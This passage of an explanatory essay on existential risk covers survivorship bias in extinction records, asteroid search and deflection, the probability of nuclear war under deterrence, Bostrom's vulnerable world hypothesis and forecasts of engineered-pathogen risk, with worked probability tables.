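These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But a record of 200,000 years cannot rule out a risk that would almost certainly kill us within a million years. We would need a record of about 22 million years to show by this method, at the 10% level, that humanity had a 90% chance of lasting a million years. The longest record in the table, that of the genus *Homo*, may also understate the risk to a single species, because the genus survived while most of its species died out.

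### Only survivors can look back

People exist only if their ancestors avoided extinction, so perhaps they would find a long history behind them however dangerous the world was. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this with a toy model in which a catastrophe has probability P and our ancestors survive it with probability Q. By Bayes' rule, the people who exist afterwards will find the catastrophe in their past with probability PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, that probability is only about 9%. If Q is zero, they will never find a catastrophe in their past, however high P is.

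In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that the Earth's long survival is no evidence that planet-destroying events, such as a breakdown of the vacuum of space, are rare, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. But if such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, and the Earth formed relatively late. From the ages of planets, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated with 99.9% confidence that these events happen at most once per billion years on average. At that rate, the chance of escaping one for 100 million years is about 90%.

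Snyder-Beattie and colleagues addressed the problem for human extinction in general. They considered only lineages that last long enough to study their own past, and modelled four ways of reaching that stage: a single chance event, a chance event that becomes more likely with time, a series of chance steps, and a fixed wait.

If observers arise through a single chance event, the bias is small. However rare observers are, correcting for it multiplies the likelihood of a given rate μ by at most 1 + μt. This factor grows slowly while the original likelihood shrinks fast, so the bound of one in 87,000 loosens only to about one in 51,000, and the bound of one in 14,000 to one in 12,000. A lineage in great danger must produce observers quickly if it is to produce them before it dies out. Suppose extinction typically comes within 1,000 years, while observers take a million years on average to appear.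 The few lineages that produce observers will typically do so in about 1,000 years, so their scholars will find a very short history.

This reasoning fails if there is a fixed wait before observers can appear. If that wait were 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of a 200,000-year record would count as evidence, and the 10% bound would be about one in 2,200 a year. The second and third models give similar results if they make it almost impossible for observers to appear early.

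Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such models implausible. At an extinction rate of one in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in 485 million (their paper gives one in 200 million). For the bias to hide a rate that high, the chance of science developing within the first 10,000 years would have to be even smaller than that, and they think such a low estimate is overconfident. They add that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is only indirect evidence, because making art is much simpler than dating fossils, but their argument requires only a tiny chance that science could have developed that early.

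The fossil record of other mammals provides a separate check, because we can study those species whether or not they survived. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a one in 560,000 chance of extinction per year for each species. This is well within the bounds from our own species' record. Mass extinctions are much rarer, with 18 in the past 541 million years.

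One estimate is that a volcanic eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happens about every 17,000 years, although an older estimate puts the interval at 1.1 million years. If the first is right, our species has lived through about a dozen. If each had carried a one-in-six chance of killing everyone, our chance of surviving all twelve would have been about 11%, so most such eruptions are probably much less deadly than that. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* mentions a speculative hypothesis that the largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, may have cut the human population to around a thousand. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point to archaeological evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

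### How much natural risk is negligible

Ord estimates natural existential risk at one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year, which is slightly below the lowest bound in the table. This risk is negligible over a millennium, but if it stayed constant, humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years and less than one chance in 10^43 of lasting 100 million.

Modern conditions could raise or lower the present rate. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live. A large, widespread population is harder to wipe out than a few bands of hunter-gatherers. But a new disease can now spread through air travel, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their bound does not cover risks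 that human activity has increased.

The bound also does not cover every existential catastrophe. People 100,000 years ago had no advanced civilisation to lose, so their survival is no evidence about whether a huge eruption could permanently destroy one while leaving some people alive.

### Finding asteroids

Astronomers can search for individual asteroids rather than rely on averages. When the US Congress ordered a full search in 1998 for near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, astronomers knew of about 200, or about 20% of the total, according to Astronomy (2025). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of December 2025* (2025) lists 873, with an estimated 50 left to find, which makes the search about 95% complete.

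The search for smaller asteroids is much less complete. According to the same NASA figures, astronomers have found 11,343 asteroids wider than 140 metres, about 45% of the estimated total, and have about 14,000 still to find. NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, put the share at about 40% in February 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). For asteroids 100 to 300 metres across, BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *We've now found 40,000 asteroids that could pose a threat to Earth* puts it at only about 30%. Asteroids of these sizes could devastate a city or a region but would not threaten the human species.

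Congress has told NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres and larger. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* describes NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that should help after its planned launch in September 2027. It will detect the heat of asteroids that are too dark for ordinary telescopes or too close to the Sun in the sky. Comets will remain a problem, since they often arrive from the outer Solar System with little warning.

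According to NASA, no known asteroid larger than 140 metres has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next 100 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that asteroids at least a kilometre wide hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or a one in 5,000 chance per century. If the 873 known asteroids of that size will all miss us this century, and the 50 not yet found are as likely to hit as the average asteroid of that size, the search has reduced the estimated chance of an impact this century to roughly one in 90,000.

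This improvement came from astronomers learning that the danger this century was lower than they could previously be sure of. Asteroids still hit the Earth as often as before. The same thing happened on a small scale with the asteroid 2024 YR4, which seemed to have a chance of hitting the Moon in December 2032. The Watchers reported that measurements from the James Webb Space Telescope ruled this out, so the asteroid had been on course to miss all along.

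The difference between lowering a hazard and learning that it is low is crucial to long-term survival. If astronomers had a perfect catalogue but nobody could deflect an asteroid, they might truthfully announce that the next thousand centuries were safe, but they would eventually have to announce an impact. Over millions of years, there would be as many impacts as if they had never looked. The catalogue would also go out of date. ESA's *Glimpses of Hera's target asteroids inspire new science* (2024) gives the mean lifetime of near-Earth objects as 12.5 million years, so over 100 million years new ones would replace nearly all of those we know.

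### Moving an asteroid

People can lower the hazard by changing an asteroid's course. NASA first tested this on 26 September 2022, when it crashed its half-tonne DART spacecraft into Dimorphos at about 6 kilometres per second. Dimorphos is about 150 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. Neither threatens the Earth. Astronomers measured the effect by timing Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes before the crash. *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that the impact shortened the orbit by 33 minutes, or just under 5%.

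Accounts differ on how well this change was predicted. In 2024 the European Space Agency (ESA) put it at the upper end of predictions, whereas IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) calls it much greater than predicted. ESA's Hera spacecraft has since found a crater across the whole width of Dimorphos, which is now tumbling chaotically. Researchers still need the asteroid's mass to work out how much momentum the collision transferred. Michael Kueppers, Hera's mission scientist, said in The Straits Times' *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft* (2026) that they need such details to use the method on another asteroid.

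DART's target, Dimorphos, was also small. An asteroid 5 kilometres wide would have about 36,000 times its mass if it were equally dense, so the same push would change its speed by only 1/36,000 as much. Even a tiny change can turn a hit into a miss if it comes early enough, but DART did not show that we could deflect an asteroid large enough to cause our extinction.

### Deflection as a danger

Anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth may also be able to push one towards it. Thorstad reports in *High risk, low reward* that Ord thinks research into deflection would be a bad idea for this reason. The technology would probably have uses in mining and war, and these uses would be more likely to send an asteroid towards us than away. Thorstad treats this as a case where safety work may increase the danger, within a wider argument about whether richer societies become safer.

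This objection is hard to dismiss because the natural risk is low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, or one chance in 60,000 per century. Even if every such impact would kill everyone, a perfect defence could reduce the risk by at most that much. If somebody were more likely than that to use the defence to cause an equally deadly impact in a given century, it would do more harm than good. The benefit this century is even smaller, because astronomers have already found most of the large asteroids.

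Defenders of deflection can reply that an asteroid makes a poor weapon. An attacker would need a suitable one and would have to steer it precisely, perhaps for years, while others could watch. A state that wanted to destroy an enemy could do so faster with nuclear weapons. A spacecraft like DART could hardly move an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity, but that also limits the spacecraft's value as a defence. Any system powerful enough to stop such an asteroid could be powerful enough to redirect one towards Earth. The difficulty of aiming also offers less protection against an accident, or against someone who wanted to kill everyone.

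A more practical answer is for governments to wait to build a powerful deflector until someone finds a threat. Astronomers can keep searching in the meantime without any technology for moving asteroids. Waiting would work for an asteroid detected decades before impact, but probably not for a comet detected only a few months before. Thorstad also mentions stockpiling food, which would help people survive an impact without creating a way to redirect asteroids. He adds that full safety would still require the ability to deflect large asteroids.

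Waiting makes sense for the next few centuries, but a civilisation that hopes to last 100 million years should expect about 17 impacts by asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide. It will probably need a way to deflect them, and will then have to keep the risk of misuse extremely low for as long as it has one. If every impact of that size were fatal, a civilisation with no defence would have an 85% chance of surviving this hazard for a million years. With a perfect defence that carried a one-in-10,000 chance of fatal misuse each century, its chance of surviving that long would fall to 37%.

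## Nuclear deterrence

Unlike the average rate at which large asteroids arrive, the chance of nuclear war depends on what people do. Governments watch and respond to one another, so the risk can rise or fall within days. If opposing forces hold any existential risk in a dynamic equilibrium, it is the risk of nuclear war. But scientists have argued since at least 1960 that an ongoing danger of this kind must eventually end in disaster.

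### What balances what

Under nuclear deterrence, each of two hostile states keeps enough nuclear weapons to devastate the other even after a surprise attack, so neither expects to gain by striking first. Fear of retaliation balances each side's reasons to attack. The absence of nuclear war stays constant under this balance, though the arsenals have shrunk. In the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had about 50,000 nuclear weapons between them, according to the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman in *Nuclear War*. The whole world had an estimated 13,410 in September 2020, according to Hellman and Cerf (2021) in *An existential discussion*.

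Governments correct disturbances to this balance in two ways. If one state acquires weapons that might destroy the other's forces on the ground, the other can build more weapons or hide them in submarines, which takes years. In a crisis, leaders who see war coming can back away within days. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The American arsenal was far larger, but even a slight prospect of nuclear war deterred President Kennedy, and he accepted a compromise that included quietly removing American missiles from Turkey. The essay argues that the heightened risk of nuclear war in 1962 made it less likely in 1963.

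Nobody knows how large a disturbance nuclear deterrence can withstand. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes each nuclear state as having an inclination to use its weapons and a threshold above which it attacks. Wars, crises and false alarms raise the inclination. The threshold depends on the leaders in office, the strength of the international norm against nuclear use, and the state's other weapons. The inclination and the threshold both change over time, and outsiders can only guess how far apart they are on a given day.

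Measures that strengthen deterrence in one respect can weaken it in another. Weapons on high alert are harder to destroy in a first strike, but they are also easier to launch by accident or without permission. Cutting arsenals reduces the damage a war could do. However, the Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* argued during the Cold War that very small forces could make war more plausible because they would be less intimidating and more vulnerable.

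### Accident, false alarm and escalation

Baum and colleagues model 14 ways a nuclear war could start. In six of them, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's announcement of the model, a state starts the war on purpose. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack and launches what it thinks is a counterattack.

Wars started by mistake are a problem for the idea that deterrence is an equilibrium. The readiness to retaliate that deters a deliberate attack could also turn a false alarm into a war. According to Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?*, American early-warning systems indicated in 1960, with "99.9% certainty", that Russian missiles were on their way. Officers eventually worked out that the system had detected the moon rising.

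Accidents can also happen without any alarm. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and a declassified report quoted by Rethink Priorities found that only one low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe. During a crisis, a government might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a war.

Escalation is harder to trace to a single fault. An essay from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation points out that people under great stress often behave irrationally, and that even decisions that seem rational can lead to outcomes nobody wants. *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020) describes several such moments on 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban crisis. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. An American spy plane strayed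 into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles that their pilots could fire on their own. A Soviet missile shot down another spy plane over Cuba. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack the missile site if this happened, but Kennedy decided against it.

Deterrence depends on corrections like Kennedy's decision, but he could not correct for a torpedo he didn't know about. Baum and colleagues note that accounts of what happened on the submarine differ. In one, a fellow officer had to stop the captain from firing the torpedo, while in another the crew never came close to firing it.

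### From a small yearly risk to certainty

In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* (1960), the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow argued on statistical grounds that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, "some of them are going to blow up, through accident, or folly, or madness". Without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, he said, the arms race would accelerate, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and some of those bombs would go off within ten. He called this a certainty, whereas limiting nuclear arms carried only a risk.

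China did test a bomb in 1964. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop all tests except those underground, so Snow's condition was only partly met. The arms race continued, but by 1970 no nuclear weapon had exploded in war or by accident, and none has since. Snow was wrong to infer a date, because his argument didn't include the yearly chance of an explosion. If that chance never drops below some fixed level, an explosion will happen eventually, whether the level is one in ten or one in a million.

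Hellman's 1985 essay *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* put the argument in mathematical form. It divided the world's possible conditions into "armed defense" and "global war". Before nuclear weapons, the world could return from global war to armed defense, as it did in 1918 and 1945. Engineers assume the worst when lives are at stake, so Hellman proposed treating global nuclear war as an absorbing state, meaning one the world can never leave. A world that runs some risk of entering that state every year will end up there with probability one, like a person who keeps playing Russian roulette.

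If the risk of nuclear war is a constant 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. The chance is about 46% over the 78 years that a child born today might live, and about one in 23,000 over a thousand years.

Hellman also claimed that war is inevitable even if its probability varies with time, as long as it stays above zero. That is wrong, because if the probability falls fast enough, its sum over time is finite. He came closer to the right condition in *Risk of Nuclear War Higher Than Ever*, another Cold War essay, now reprinted online, where he wrote that the only way to survive is to keep reducing the probability, "driving it ever closer to zero".

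How fast the yearly risk falls makes a great difference. The Strategist quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1% this year and each year's risk is 80% of the last, the chance of a nuclear war at any time in the future is only 5%. If each year's risk is instead 99% of the last, that chance is about 63%, the same as the chance of a nuclear war within a single century at a constant 1% a year.

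The Strategist objects to the comparison with coins and revolvers because coin tosses are independent, whereas a frightening crisis can make the next one less likely. This undermines the assumption of a constant risk, but not multiplying the yearly chances of survival. Events can also raise the risk. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the world had been playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before the war in Ukraine and once a year during it. With a six-chambered revolver, the risk would rise from about 1% a year to 17%.

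*Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (Baum, 2018) reviews another argument that nuclear war is inevitable. Bernard Bereanu modelled false alarms that occur at random. He assumed that missiles would take less and less time to reach their targets, and that a state would launch its own if it could not resolve an alarm before the suspected missiles would land. Under these assumptions, war happens with probability one. But Baum notes that missile speeds have not changed much and that warning systems may have improved. People have also held back while an alarm was unresolved, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

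### Estimates of the yearly risk

Hellman published his first estimate in 2008 and later explained it in a Stanford University course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. He considered only crises over Cuba and divided the path to full-scale war into four steps. He found three events between 1960 and 2010 that could have set off a major crisis, or 6% a year. One of the three did, which gives a 2% chance of a crisis each year. He put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%. His final estimate was 0.02% to 0.5% a year, which implies a further 10% to 50% chance that first use leads to full-scale war. He regarded this estimate as a lower bound because it left out every other cause.

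The third step is the hardest to estimate from history. Kennedy thought the odds of war in 1962 were "somewhere between one out of three and even", while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about one in 100. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure, partly because nobody in Washington had known about the nuclear torpedoes. If Hellman had used that figure, the bottom of his range would have been 0.002%.

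Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, also allowed for false alarms and for conventional wars that turn nuclear. For the Cuban crisis he used a probability of 21.3%, halfway between Bundy's figure and the middle of Kennedy's range. Baum points out that many of Lundgren's other inputs were personal estimates and that Lundgren gave no ranges for them. Baum also reviews a 2013 study of wars started by false alarms, in which Anthony Barrett and colleagues did use ranges. Their data were American false alarms from 1977 to 1983, so they had to assume that such alarms are as frequent today.

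| Estimate | Event | Main evidence | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a crisis over Cuba | Three possible triggers in 50 years, participants' opinions | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues, first set of assumptions | US–Russian war after a false alarm | False alarms, 1977–1983 | 0.02% to 7% |
| Barrett and colleagues, second set | The same | The same | 0.001% to 5% |
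| Lundgren | Nuclear war from any of three causes | Past crises and alarms, personal estimates | About 1.4% (61% over 66 years) |
| Hellman, 2020 | Full-scale war | Years without war, near misses | 0.3% to 3% |

The estimates cover different events, so they don't strictly contradict one another. But the second range from Barrett and colleagues spans a factor of 5,000 for one kind of war between two countries.

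Baum and colleagues collected 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, the only nuclear war so far. They declined to give a probability of nuclear war because experts disagree about how close each incident came to it. Some think that many came very close, others that none has since 1945. If the other 59 incidents, spread over 73 years, each had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, the yearly risk was about 0.8%, compared with about 0.008% if each chance was one in 10,000.

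### Eighty years without a nuclear war

Hellman compares each year of deterrence to the toss of a coin that has so far always come up tails. If the risk of failure were a constant 10% a year, the chance of deterrence lasting 80 years would be about one in 4,600. That chance would be 9% at a risk of 3% a year, 45% at 1%, 92% at 0.1%, and 99% at 0.01%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a risk of 10% a year and some evidence against 3%, but it hardly distinguishes 0.1% from 0.01%. Over 10,000 years, the chance of deterrence lasting would be about 37% at 0.01% a year, but only about one in 22,000 at 0.1%.

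Hellman rejects 0.1% a year for a different reason. It would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war, and he expects roughly ten crises as serious as the Cuban missile crisis and a hundred lesser ones in that time. The argument depends on how dangerous each crisis is. If the ten serious ones each had a 10% chance of ending in full-scale war, they alone would produce one war on average, and 0.1% would be too low once the lesser crises were added. If Bundy was right and the chance is nearer 1%, 0.1% could be too high.

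Near misses are therefore ambiguous evidence. They show that dangerous situations arise often, but also that people usually stop them from getting worse. CRASSH's *Less Hollywood, more car crash*, an analysis from a Cambridge research centre, concludes that "cool heads tend to prevail", though it finds even a low chance of escalation too high for comfort. If each of the 59 incidents had carried a 10% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been about 0.2%. Most must have been much safer, although one or two could still have been extremely dangerous.

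Survivorship bias distorts the record of no nuclear war since 1945 less than it distorts the record of extinctions, because most of the nuclear wars that could have happened would have left people alive to write about them. The absence of one is therefore some evidence that the risk has been low. It is weaker evidence about future risk, because the number of nuclear states has risen from one to nine and the weapons have changed.

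### From war to existential catastrophe

These percentages are estimates of the chance of nuclear war, not of existential risk. Baum and colleagues count any nuclear attack by one state on another as nuclear war, whether it involves one bomb or thousands. The existential risk from nuclear war is the chance of a war multiplied by the chance that such a war would end civilisation for good.

That second chance depends largely on nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight, and harvests would then fail even in countries that no bomb had hit. In 1985 Hellman thought life might well disappear from the Earth. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, calls nuclear war a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one, "as is sometimes carelessly claimed". He also describes its consequences as highly uncertain, so the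 worst of them are hard to rule out.

The uncertainties include how many cities would burn, how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, and how much food survivors could store, grow and share. Baum considers the fate of survivors a major unknown in any global catastrophe that leaves some. Permanent ruin would also require that the survivors never rebuild.

Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at about one in 1,000. Together with Hellman's 1% a year, that implies that a century with at least one full-scale nuclear war would have only about one chance in 600 of ending civilisation for good. The next table keeps Hellman's 1% and varies the chance that a war ends civilisation for good, assuming that survivors always rebuild their arsenals and run the same risk again.

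| Chance that a full-scale war is existential | Existential risk per century | Survival over 1,000 years | Survival over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 0.004% | practically nil |
| 10% | 10% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 99% | 90% |

Even in the bottom row, which looks reassuring, a civilisation that lasted 10,000 years at this rate would fight about a hundred full-scale nuclear wars. People seem unlikely to rebuild their arsenals each time and learn nothing, so the assumption of a constant rate becomes less plausible the more survivable the wars are. On the other hand, each war might leave survivors with fewer resources and a worse chance of recovering from the next.

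Long-term survival therefore requires a negligible chance of a nuclear war that civilisation never recovers from, which is a weaker condition than a negligible chance of any nuclear war. The difference affects how low the risk of war must be. In *Acceptable Nuclear Risks*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, Hellman applies a criterion from a 1957 report on accidental nuclear explosions and gets a maximum acceptable risk of full-scale war of about 0.0005% a year, at least 100 times lower than his own estimate of the actual risk. At that maximum, civilisation would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a million years if every full-scale war were existential, but a 95% chance if only one in a hundred were.

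### Ending the standing risk

A state risk stops accumulating when the condition that causes it ends. Hellman's 1985 essay therefore adds a third condition, a "world beyond war", which he also treats as an absorbing state. War is then no longer certain, because the world may reach permanent peace first. If the yearly chance is 1% for global war and 2% for permanent peace, the chance of ending in war is one in three.

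This works only if the peace is permanent. Hellman writes in *Nuclear War* that eliminating every weapon would not be enough, because people would still know how to build them and would be under great pressure to do so in a war. If a disarmed world had a fixed yearly chance of returning to its old condition, nuclear war would again be certain eventually. He therefore wants to abolish war as well as the weapons.

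Disarmament could also make other wars more likely. Baum describes a trade-off in which nuclear weapons may make major wars rarer but far more destructive. He once concluded that the danger of nuclear winter justified rapid disarmament, but has since said he is not convinced by his own analysis, partly because it left out the long-term effects on civilisation.

Garwin's example would require governments to cut the yearly risk by almost 90% every decade, forever. Existing treaties do not commit them to anything like this. A United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons entered into force in 2021, but The Strategist noted in 2022 that none of the nine nuclear states had signed it. New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, allowed only one extension, which expired on 5 February 2026.

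## Engineered pathogens and the risk of new inventions

Scrapping every nuclear weapon would end one danger, but people could still invent another. In 1930 nobody could have listed nuclear war as a threat to humanity, because the physicist Leo Szilard didn't think of the nuclear chain reaction until 1933. A civilisation that keeps inventing therefore has to survive dangers that don't exist yet, and engineered pathogens are a leading example.

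### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls and none has been black, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

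His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. Real ones need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Szilard could not have kept the easy method secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too, and he could hardly have persuaded them to keep quiet without telling them why. Some people would then have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened. If civilisation had collapsed, the danger would have returned as soon as the survivors relearned how to make glass and electricity.

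The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the present world order, which he describes by three features:

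- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- There is no reliable way to solve global problems of cooperation when states' vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

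Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Civilisation might recover from that, so a world can be vulnerable in this sense without facing an existential catastrophe. He also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophes, which is the one that bears on long-term survival. He regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

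He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Small groups can cause mass destruction | Preventive policing |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by using a devastating weapon | Global governance |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many people gain from small harms that add up to a disaster | Global governance |
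| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden, disastrous flaw | More caution, if everyone shares it |

The last example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into a strange form of matter. Physicists think this has a negligible chance of happening, but their calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that scientists made their mistake in this calculation and not in the earlier one, which found that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

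Engineered pathogens could create a Type 1 vulnerability even if they were fairly hard to make, because a single release of a sufficiently deadly one could kill billions. A weapon that destroys one city would devastate civilisation only if hundreds of people used it.

### What would stabilise the world

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He rejects a complete halt to invention because it is unrealistic and because, in his view, permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection comes first. This can give people more time to prepare, but it doesn't help if a danger has no adequate defence.

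Changing motives would do little against Type 1 dangers. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would need one willing user, a thousand or a million to cause devastation. If each tenfold range is equally likely, halving the number of willing users prevents devastation only when the number needed lies between the new total and the old one.

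The remaining options are policing and governance. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If 8,000 of them each made one attempt and the police stopped 99.9%, about eight would succeed. If a single success could end civilisation, keeping the risk near zero would require near-perfect policing. Even for a 90% chance of stopping all 8,000 attempts, the police could miss no more than about one in 76,000.

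Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would look for suspicious activity, and officers would check what it found and could send police or a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would have to monitor and restrain states in a similar way, and force any state that refused to police its own citizens to do so.

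### The model in numbers

Suppose each new class of invention has a chance q of causing an existential catastrophe. The chance of surviving n classes is then (1 − q)^n. If q is 0.1%, a civilisation has about a 90% chance of surviving a hundred classes. Each class is a step risk, so introducing them more slowly spreads the risk over more years but doesn't improve these odds.

Faster invention can raise the hazard rate per century steeply, even if no single invention is more dangerous than the last. If people invent ten classes per century, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 90%. If the number per century starts at ten and doubles every century, people will invent over 10,000 classes in that time, and the chance of surviving them all is about one in 28,000.

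History provides little evidence about q, the chance that a new class of invention wipes out humanity. If people had already invented a hundred classes, a q of 3% would have given them only a 5% chance of surviving them all, while a q of 0.1% would have given them about a 90% chance. There is also no agreed way to divide inventions into classes, and later inventions may be more powerful than earlier ones. Survivorship bias is also stronger here than for nuclear war.

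The table shows how different assumptions change the result.

| Assumption (q starts at 0.1%) | Survival after 100 classes | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless stock, constant q | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| Only 1,000 classes exist, each with an independent 0.1% chance of ruin | 90% | 37% | 37% (nothing left to invent) |
| Only 1,000 classes exist, and exactly one is ruinous | 90% | 0% | 0% |
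| Endless stock, q falls by 1% with each class | 94% | 90% | 90% |

A finite stock of inventions limits this source of danger, but the second and third rows show that this isn't always enough. In the second row, the 37% is the chance that the urn never held a black ball. If it does hold one, a civilisation that empties the urn is certain to draw it. To survive, the civilisation must stop before drawing that ball or be ready for it.

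The last row represents readiness. The chance q is the chance that an invention is ruinous by default multiplied by the chance that people then fail to protect themselves in time. If 1% of inventions are ruinous by default but people cope with 90% of those, q is 0.1%. Improving defences can therefore make q fall fast enough for its sum over successive inventions to stay finite, even if people never stop making inventions that are ruinous by default.

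In *ASI existential risk*, an essay on why experts disagree about superintelligent AI, Nielsen (2025) writes that such defences have usually developed as problems appeared, while people mostly allowed innovation to continue. For every asbestos or leaded petrol, he argues, there are thousands of inventions whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. He doubts that this will keep working, because nothing guarantees that defence is as easy as attack, and because some capabilities arrive suddenly, as the atomic bomb did after Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, told President Truman that it would never go off.

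Timing matters again when protection comes after the danger. Suppose a new technology carries a 1% chance of catastrophe a year until someone develops a defence. The total risk is about 5% if that takes five years and about 39% if it takes fifty. Bostrom describes such vulnerabilities as opening and closing, but if no defence is possible, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

Ending invention would also leave existing dangers in place. Suppose a civilisation survives a hundred classes of invention and then stops inventing, but its existing weapons and knowledge still carry a risk of 0.1% a century. It would avoid every later black ball, but its chance of lasting another million years would be only 0.005%. Even losing its technology might not make it safe. Bostrom notes that people could still have stockpiles of nuclear weapons after forgetting how to make new ones.

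### Forecasts of biological risk

The best-known forecasts for engineered pathogens come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used them to ask whether faster science does more good than harm. About half of the tournament's 170 participants were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of short-term forecasting, and the rest were experts on the risks. Participants made forecasts alone, revised them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and then debated them in mixed groups before revising them again.

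The table gives the median final forecasts for a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years.

| Type of pathogen | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered | Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered | Experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

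Both groups expected engineered pathogens to be a greater danger than natural ones by 2100. The experts put the chance of a first such engineered pandemic at about 7% between 2030 and 2050, but only about 2.4% in the following fifty years. Taken literally, these figures imply that the yearly risk rises and then falls to about a seventh of its peak, much as the time of perils hypothesis predicts. But they are medians of answers to separate questions, so perhaps no individual expert held this view.

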